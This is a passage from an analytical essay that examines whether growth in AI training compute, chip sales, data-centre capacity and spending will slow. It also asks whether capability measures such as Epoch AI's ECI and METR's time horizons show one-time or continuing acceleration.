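The latest figure, growth of 5x a year since 2020, is based on the five largest models at each date. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute rose about 10,000-fold over the period. If r had been 0.9, annual growth would have slowed from about 14x at the start of that rise to 2.9x at the end.

The best-known record models don't show such a fall. Training compute grew 4.5x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, and 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Taken literally, these rates imply an r of 0.98, but all three compute figures are outside estimates. If the GPT-4 estimate is half the true value, r falls to 0.87, and if it is double the true value, r rises to 1.08. This comparison can rule out a growth rate that depends drastically on size, but it can't distinguish an exponential (r = 1) from the r = 0.9 and r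 = 1.1 curves, whose forecasts differ widely.

Recent models add little evidence about growth because few of the largest have published compute estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models, those whose trained weights are private, are limited after early 2025. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Extrapolating growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run in November 2026. Even the 2024 study's estimate of growth since February 2022 had a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x a year.

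Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run rose 1.69x a year, their speed 1.41x and the length of the run 1.53x. Runs can't keep getting 50% longer every year, because a three-month run would take nearly two years after five such increases. If run length stayed fixed and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, training compute would grow only 2.4x a year.

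### Chip sales

Data on new capacity is more current because chip companies report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses this revenue, chip prices and company statements about sales to estimate how many chips of each type were sold.

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing power had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024 (listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* as *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Growth in 2023 was about 6x. In the earlier Epoch AI database, total quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, and sales of the H100 itself, then Nvidia's new chip, rose thirteenfold. ChatGPT had just set off a rush of investment. The H100 also made computing power about a third cheaper than it was with Nvidia's previous chip, at the prices the database assumes.

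A one-off surge explains the fall from 6x to 2.5x at least as well as the idea that growth slows with size. Growth was not especially fast before the surge. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3x a year from 2019, but that average includes part or all of the surge, so growth in the other years must have been slower. New capacity is now growing at least that fast from a far larger base.

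Since 2024, new capacity has risen roughly tenfold. If r were 0.9, annual growth would have slowed over that time from about 2.8x to 2.2x. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown in the data, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July. The difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1 would be hard to detect in about ten quarters of such uneven data.

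The data are uneven partly because of when new chips arrive. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom supplies to Google doubled, although the number of chips rose by only 65%. Across all suppliers, Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Dividing the 2.5x annual growth in new capacity by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7x a year. Spending therefore contributes more to that growth than computing power per dollar does, so how long the growth can continue depends on money as well as chip design.

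### Why the stock ends up growing as fast as sales

The widely quoted estimate that installed compute grows 3.3x a year, like the 2.5x figure, describes sales. *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes Emberson as saying that the trend was fitted to the compute sold each quarter. If so, both figures are growth rates of new capacity, and the 3.3x figure is higher because it is older and includes the surge of 2023.

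Epoch AI estimates that the total AI compute sold had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, and that new capacity was 2.7 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. These estimates imply that the total was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, so 13.3 million was added in 2025. Dividing that by 2.7 gives 4.9 million added in 2024, which leaves a total of about 1.7 million at the end of 2023.

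The rows from 2026 onwards assume that new capacity grows exactly 2.5x a year. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | New capacity | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5x |

The stock's growth falls every year although sales keep growing at a constant rate from 2026. To see why, suppose new capacity is F₀ per year at the start and grows at a relative rate g. Adding it up over time gives a stock of

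S(t) = (F₀/g)·e^(gt) + C

where C is a constant equal to the initial stock minus F₀/g. The first term grows at the rate g and C doesn't grow at all, so C becomes a negligible part of the total and the stock's growth rate approaches g. If owners scrap a fixed share δ of their chips each year, the first term becomes F₀·e^(gt)/(g + δ) and the leftover term shrinks. The stock is then smaller, but its growth rate still approaches g.

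The stock's growth rate in the table falls as the stock gets larger, then levels off at 2.5x, because the early figures still reflect a period when sales grew faster. On a plot of growth against size, this fall could be mistaken for r below 1 or the approach to a ceiling. Growth laws are better tested on new capacity, where a real change in the pace of sales also shows up sooner.

### The largest data centres

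The largest data centre has been growing faster than new capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. The record was 80,000 H100-equivalents then, and the current holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power doubles only every ten months, or grows 2.3x a year, which implies that computing power per watt grows about 1.4x a year.

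Known building plans suggest slower growth. The largest site expected by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site in November 2026 is expected to have 1.5 million, so capacity at the largest site would grow about 2.2x a year over those fourteen months. Companies may expand existing sites faster than planned, but a data centre of this scale takes about two years to build, so a new project is unlikely to overtake Hyperion by then.

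### Leading laboratories and the rest of the world

The largest developers' computing power has also grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the computing power OpenAI uses rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This is a 17-fold rise, or about 4x a year, while the world's total grew about twelvefold. The estimate is more reliable than most because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which tripled each year.

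At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together with OpenAI, they had about 6.1 million. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, around 16 million were in operation worldwide, and the five laboratories had somewhat under 40% of them. With a delay of two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

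A laboratory gains share when its compute grows faster than the world total. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5x a year, as it is on course to do at the current pace of sales, the two companies would need all of it after about three and a half years.

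Recent spending points to continued gains. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, compared with about 1.7x for spending on new chips worldwide. But spending overstates growth in computing power when rental prices rise, and by May 2026 the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year.

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a limited time, through longer runs and use of a larger share of the world's chips. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. Four more years of growth at 5x a year would make the largest run 625 times bigger, while growth at 2.5x a year would make it 39 times bigger, even if chip sales never slowed.

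## Why compute growth may slow as compute gets larger

Compute data up to 2026 do not show growth slowing because of size, but there are good reasons to expect that it eventually will. A larger build-out takes longer to plan and build, costs a larger share of the world's income, and needs more electricity and memory chips than suppliers can deliver at short notice. Some of these pressures would lower the growth rate a little with every tenfold increase in compute. Others would have no effect until compute reached a certain level and would then end one source of growth, so they would not show up in the trend beforehand.

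### Longer lead times

The lead time of an AI project is the delay between planning it and putting the finished model into use. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount that a laboratory invests in computing:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
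| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times in the table rise by roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI argues that investors will scale up about tenfold at a time, because the returns on a system a thousand times larger are too uncertain for anyone to pay for it in one go. They will look at what each stage earns before they pay for the next. As lead times lengthen, they wait longer for that information, and growth slows.

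Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock of compute at more than $15 billion in mid-2025, growing 2.2x a year. The growth figure comes from just two estimates of OpenAI's spending on compute, about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay the cluster until around 2035.

That delay is much longer than one extra year per tenfold increase would cause. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 2.2 = 2.9 years. Adding a year makes it 3.9 years, which is still exponential growth, at 1.8x a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the total delay would be 1.8 years.

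Other ways of adding up the delays give later dates:

| Rule | Delay | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenfold increase takes 2.9 years | none | late 2030 |
| Every tenfold increase takes 3.9 years | 1.8 years | 2032 |
| The next tenfold increase takes 3.9 years, the one after it 4.9 | 2.6 years | 2033 |
| The whole lead time at $1 trillion comes on top of the 2030 date | 4.5 years | 2035 |

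Epoch AI does not spell out its calculation, but adding the whole lead time reproduces its date. A trillion dollars is 4.5 tenfold increases above $30 million, the level at which lead times start to matter, so this rule adds 4.5 years. But the rule counts delays that have already happened. OpenAI's $15 billion compute stock is 2.7 tenfold increases above $30 million, so by the same rule it should have arrived 2.7 years later than it did.

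Epoch AI's reasoning fits better with a rule in which the next tenfold increase in compute takes 3.9 years and the one after it takes 4.9, since investors who wait for results have to wait longer each time. Under this rule, growth also keeps slowing as compute gets larger, from 1.8x a year over the next tenfold increase to 1.6x and then 1.5x over the following two, but there is no ceiling on compute.

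Growth may not fall as far as 1.8x a year. Lead times were already lengthening while OpenAI's compute grew from millions of dollars to billions, so the 2.2x trend probably includes some of the slowdown. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months to lead times, which would leave growth at 2.0x a year.

### Faster and parallel construction

A constant lead time delays the whole growth curve without changing its slope. Growth slows only if lead times keep lengthening or companies wait for one project to finish before starting a larger one. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts some doubt on both conditions.

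The best-known counterexample to long lead times is Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips that xAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI's essay treats it as an exception, but xAI nearly repeated it on a larger scale with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's records show that Colossus 2 had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents by 19 October.

Other companies are also building faster. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, compared with two to three years in the 2025 table. The 2025 essay put Meta's Hyperion at late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be running by January 2028.

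Published plans can also miss expansions that companies make at short notice. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's list of future record sites listed Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July and nothing larger until October 2027. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million.

Companies can also avoid the longest lead times by building several smaller sites at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from five sites whose developers already had the scarce inputs, such as power connections and permits. Five sites built in parallel take about as long as the slowest of them. Building in parallel helps less with the lead times of chip factories, because every site needs chips from the same few factories.

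Anthropic's lenders also funded the next scale of compute before seeing returns from the previous one. They committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips and are paying it out in about 16 instalments over just over a year, as the equipment arrives.

OpenAI's spending has so far risen faster than either version of Epoch AI's forecast. Starting from $13 billion in mid-2025, spending would reach $29 billion a year later if it grew 2.2x, or $23 billion if it grew 1.8x. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Higher chip prices account for part of this increase, but even if OpenAI paid 30% more for the same computing power, its computing power would still grow 2.3x.

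OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, which is slower than its earlier tripling but faster than Epoch AI's lead-time argument implies. OpenAI has also forecast slower growth in spending, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses those forecasts to estimate the effect on capability.

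The lead-time argument may still hold at larger scales, because OpenAI has not yet reached the scale at which it would need new chip factories, and part of its growth came from renting a larger share of the world's chips. Lead times may already have delayed some models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a lull in very large training runs partly to companies running out of chips and having to wait for data centres. It predicts a pause rather than a halt. On a chart of training compute, such a pause would look like a slowdown caused by size until the new data centres opened.

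### The longest useful training run

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, but developers have an economic reason to stop lengthening them. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start training now, or wait and train for a shorter time with better chips and algorithms.

Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a relative rate g, and the developer keeps the ones available at the start of the run. A run of length T that ends on the fixed date then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

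T·e^(−gT)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, T, and the second falls because a longer run must start earlier, with older technology. Their product is largest when T = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and computing power per dollar 1.35x. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

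Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Reaching it would cause a single drop in the growth rate of training compute, to the rate set by growth in the number and speed of chips.

The ceiling on the length of a training run depends on the pace of progress rather than on how much compute the run uses. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the best length would be under six months. At 2x a year, it would be about twelve months.

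It's unclear whether developers choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. Past run lengths fit all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but did not support its account of how researchers plan runs. Developers can also add newly bought chips partway through a run, as Epoch AI acknowledges, or make up for the limit by using more chips from the start.

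### A larger share of compute for training

Training compute can outgrow the stock of chips while developers give training a larger share of it. If training compute grows by a factor a each year and the stock by a factor b, a share s reaches 100% after

ln(1/s) / ln(a/b) years

Epoch AI's 2025 essay expected laboratories to keep growing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even with that total growing only 2.2x a year. Training's share would then grow 2.3x a year, so the forecast implies that it started at between about 20% and 45%.

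Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that developers have room to shift more of their research compute to final training runs. The evidence became available after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. The run that produces a released model takes less than half of a company's research compute, and the rest goes to experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never releases. But developers also use experiments to find better algorithms, so the practical ceiling on the final run's share must be well below 100%. Growth in training compute would slow abruptly when the share reached that ceiling.

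Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for progress in AI capability rather than for the number of chips, but his reason concerns compute.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. Suppose pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 units to 2, and a second raises it to 11. In February 2026, Ord thought that developers could make about one more tenfold increase that added little to the total, and that they had enough compute for another after it. After both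 increases, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

Ord expected the timing to be messy, because new data centres and better engineering would arrive in the same period. His forecast also leaves open the chance that someone finds another kind of training that starts from a small base.

### Capital

Most of the money for AI computing comes from a few large technology companies, known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI tracks five of them: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 70% a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. If the trend continued, they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

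Growth this regular is evidence against a sharp slowdown with size, but it is little evidence for or against a mild one. With r = 0.9, a fourfold rise would have slowed annual growth only from 1.7x to 1.6x.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their spending plans during 2026. In April, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put their total at up to $725 billion. The figures in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from November, add up to about $745 billion. Alphabet alone planned up to $205 billion, more than twice the $91–93 billion it had forecast for 2025, according to CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025).

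The clearest sign of a slowdown is Microsoft's capital spending. It was 49% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). By the third quarter the increase was about 30%, and spending was $45.2 billion, below the $50.7 billion analysts expected, according to ynet's *Alphabet missed the quarter's forecasts and burned cash at a high rate* (2026). One company's spending can shift between quarters for many reasons, but Bank of America's estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for all hyperscalers in 2027 also implies growth of only about 1.5x over Epoch AI's figure for 2026.

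The companies are also running out of their own cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in that quarter, its second negative quarter in a row, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares. Companies can spend more than they earn for years if investors let them, so this does not cap growth, but growth now depends more on lenders.

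World output limits how large AI spending can get. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it grew 1.7x a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in about four and a half years and all of it in about nine. Spending will level off long before that unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) extrapolates the total capital that AI companies had raised, which was growing 2.2x a year at OpenAI, 3.3x at xAI and 3.5x at Anthropic. If those trends continued, the three companies would have raised $780 billion by July 2027, over 60% of all US venture capital, and more than the world's total wealth by July 2033. The date when capital runs out depends little on the exact amount available, because at 3.5x growth a year, ten times as much capital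 would last less than two years longer.

Anthropic's build-out shows how a company can get past the first of those limits. In November 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was less than $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly that much in debt for the project. Other companies promised to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backed the data centre rent. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it didn't. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

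That seems right for projects of this size, but the guarantors' credit is limited too, and Google's parent company is already borrowing heavily for itself. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $1 trillion.

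Revenue can pay for some of the growth in compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in a year to over $40 billion. But its compute spending is larger and has also tripled, so it needs increasing amounts of money from outside investors.

Even if spending stayed constant, it would buy 1.3 to 1.5 times as much new computing capacity each year as the year before, because computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a similar rate, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Dividing the logarithm of the annual growth factor by three to four turns 5x a year into 1.5x to 1.7x, and progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. Even the *AI 2027* scenario assumed that compute would grow at half its earlier rate after 2028, according to *Comments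 on AI 2027*.

### Electricity and memory chips

The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarises the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that power will not be a problem in the United States, which can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades.

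A constant yearly addition of power would not support today's growth in AI compute for long. New computing capacity is growing 2.5x a year, and at the largest sites computing capacity per watt improves about 1.4x a year. If that improvement holds everywhere, each year's new chips need 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. Once new chips use all the power suppliers can add in a year, new capacity can grow only as fast as efficiency improves, or 1.4x a year. Doubling the yearly addition from 20 gigawatts to 40 would delay that point by about 14 months.

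Epoch AI found that the supplies of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI processors need) and advanced packaging (which joins chips together) already limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine.

So far the shortage has raised prices, which lowers the growth rate gradually because each dollar buys less computing power. Meta raised its 2026 budget to as much as $145 billion, partly because components had become more expensive.

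This kind of memory shortage arises because demand grows faster than factories can open. It need not be permanent, since record profits give memory makers a strong reason to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. If a new memory plant takes as long, any extra supply before 2030 has to come from plants already under way or from upgrades to existing ones, which take about two years.

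## Whether capability growth is exponential or faster

Analysts disagree about whether capability growth is still speeding up, while for compute the open question is when growth will slow. ECI and METR's time horizon both rose faster after 2024 than before, which could reflect a one-time increase in the growth rate or a continuing acceleration. These two readings give similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for 2030.

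### Eight curves tested on later models

The most thorough published test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fits eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for the coding benchmark WeirdML. Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, a straight line means linear growth for ECI but exponential growth for the horizon.

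| Curve for the score y at time t | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant doubling time |
| Two straight lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two constant doubling times, with a possible jump |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Doubling time changes at most once |
| a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling times shrink, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic, a + bt + ct² | Relative growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
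| Power law, a + b(t + t₀)^p with p above 1 | Relative growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential, a + b·e^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite on the date t₀ |

For the time horizon H, the last curve gives dH/dt = H(ln H − a)²/b, which is Ord's example of growth that outpaces every hyperbola near the singularity. If each doubling took a fixed percentage less time, the curve would instead be ln H = a − b ln(t₀ − t), which Epoch AI did not test.

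Epoch AI scored the curves on out-of-sample data, repeating the test each time it added an observation to the fit. For ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main score would be the error on models released within six months of the last data in the fit. It also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as using only record-setting models or only the big developers' main numbered releases, and reached the same general conclusions.

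Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started above the other line and rose two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several curves with steadily rising slopes predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence of acceleration is strong on all three measures, but that the data aren't enough to determine a precise growth rate.

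Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. That makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have concentrated on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

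The success of the two straight lines is also less impressive because the split between them relied on hindsight. Epoch AI held out the later scores when it fitted each curve, but by April 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known to separate those models from the rest. The "reasoning" label also doesn't isolate a single change, since developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

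### One bend or a continuing rise

In a trend with a single bend, some change moves progress from one steady pace to a faster one, and speeding it up again takes another change. If the pace instead rises with the level already reached, each gain raises it further, and growth keeps accelerating without any new cause.

On a plot of growth rate against size, a bend looks like a step between two flat stretches, while a continuing rise looks like a slope. A few noisy points make these patterns hard to tell apart, because both have low rates on the left and high rates on the right. Capability is also a single series, like the compute of the largest models, so the data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of date.

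Suppose the best ECI score rose 6 points a year for two years up to September 2024 and 14 points a year for the next two. Measuring time t in years from the bend, and the score from its level there, the curve

y = 10t + 2t²

passes through the start, the bend and the end. Its slope rises steadily from 2 to 18 points a year, yet it is never more than 2 points away from the bent line over those four years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single leading model is about 6 points wide.

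Six months after the data end, the two forecasts differ by only 2.5 points, so they are hard to tell apart with a six-month test. After two years they differ by 16 points, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace, and the quadratic forecast is by then rising 26 points a year.

Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. If the pace depended on size, it should also have increased among reasoning models, which have gained about 26 points since they arrived.

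The record in Epoch AI's scores rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rose 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second, whereas the quadratic above would have risen 11.8 and 15.3. These scores therefore fit a single bend better than the quadratic, though the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone is consistent with a rise of 11 to 19 points a year in the second period.

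The scores of non-reasoning models fit the simple explanation less well. They rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 11 a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Perhaps whatever sped up progress in reasoning models helped the others too. But the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, and if the true score were 121, the early pace would have been nearly 7 points a year.

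### A possible second bend at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

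A second increase so soon after the first would be evidence for a continuing rise. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, was a one-time step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this explanation. An earlier estimate that excluded those models was about 1.7.

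METR is less certain, and puts the speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times after allowing for problems with the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main reservations, which are that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

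Anthropic's public models improved faster partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI. In Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Over the same two periods, growth in the best score from any company sped up much less, from about 15 points a year to 18. Anthropic was 3 points behind the record in September 2025 and held it in June 2026. Training compute for language models went through a similar catch-up before 2020.

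### METR's doubling times by starting year

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double depends on which models it includes. The table compares estimates from the original task set with those from the enlarged set of January 2026. The last column converts the newer estimates to annual growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year |
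|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row of the enlarged set reuses old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

Later starting years give shorter doubling times, which would happen whether growth sped up once or kept speeding up. If it sped up only once, the doubling time should stop shrinking for starting years after the change. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the doubling time is about 97 days. Neither is shorter than the 89-day doubling time, but METR's confidence intervals are so wide that this is only slight evidence that the acceleration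 had stopped.

Changing the tasks accounts for part of the faster trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because older models did worse on the enlarged set and newer ones did better. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

The faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Ord makes a similar argument about training compute. If this prediction is right, the trend has bent upward once and will soon bend downward, so a curve with a continuously rising growth rate would be badly wrong.

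### The correction of March 2026 and the top of the task range

Until March 2026, METR fitted success rates against task length with a penalty that made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated their time horizons. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

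A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. Over the whole trend since 2023, it lengthens the doubling time by roughly a week. The mistake therefore had little effect on the trend, but it made the latest points look more like the start of an acceleration.

Other errors are in the same direction, because the strongest models are close to the top of the task range. No task in the set takes people more than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

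METR's own checks show that the estimate depends heavily on a small number of results. When its analyst counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, extending it to longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

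Errors in the task lengths may matter more. When length estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, with very wide uncertainty, but has no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. A bias that inflates only the newest models' horizons would make exponential growth look faster than exponential.

According to METR's results page, its original 2025 study found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Most of the faster growth came at the end of that period or after it, so the result is weak evidence about the current trend. METR added the chart's latest point, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, but that model's time horizon is too long for the tasks to measure reliably. Until METR has longer tasks, its chart can't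 show whether the growth rate has changed again.

### Four curves through METR's data

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyses METR's individual task results in a single statistical model. Moss lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR assumes they are equally hard. The analysis estimates each AI model's ability from its pattern of successes. It then tries four shapes for how ability changes with release date: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

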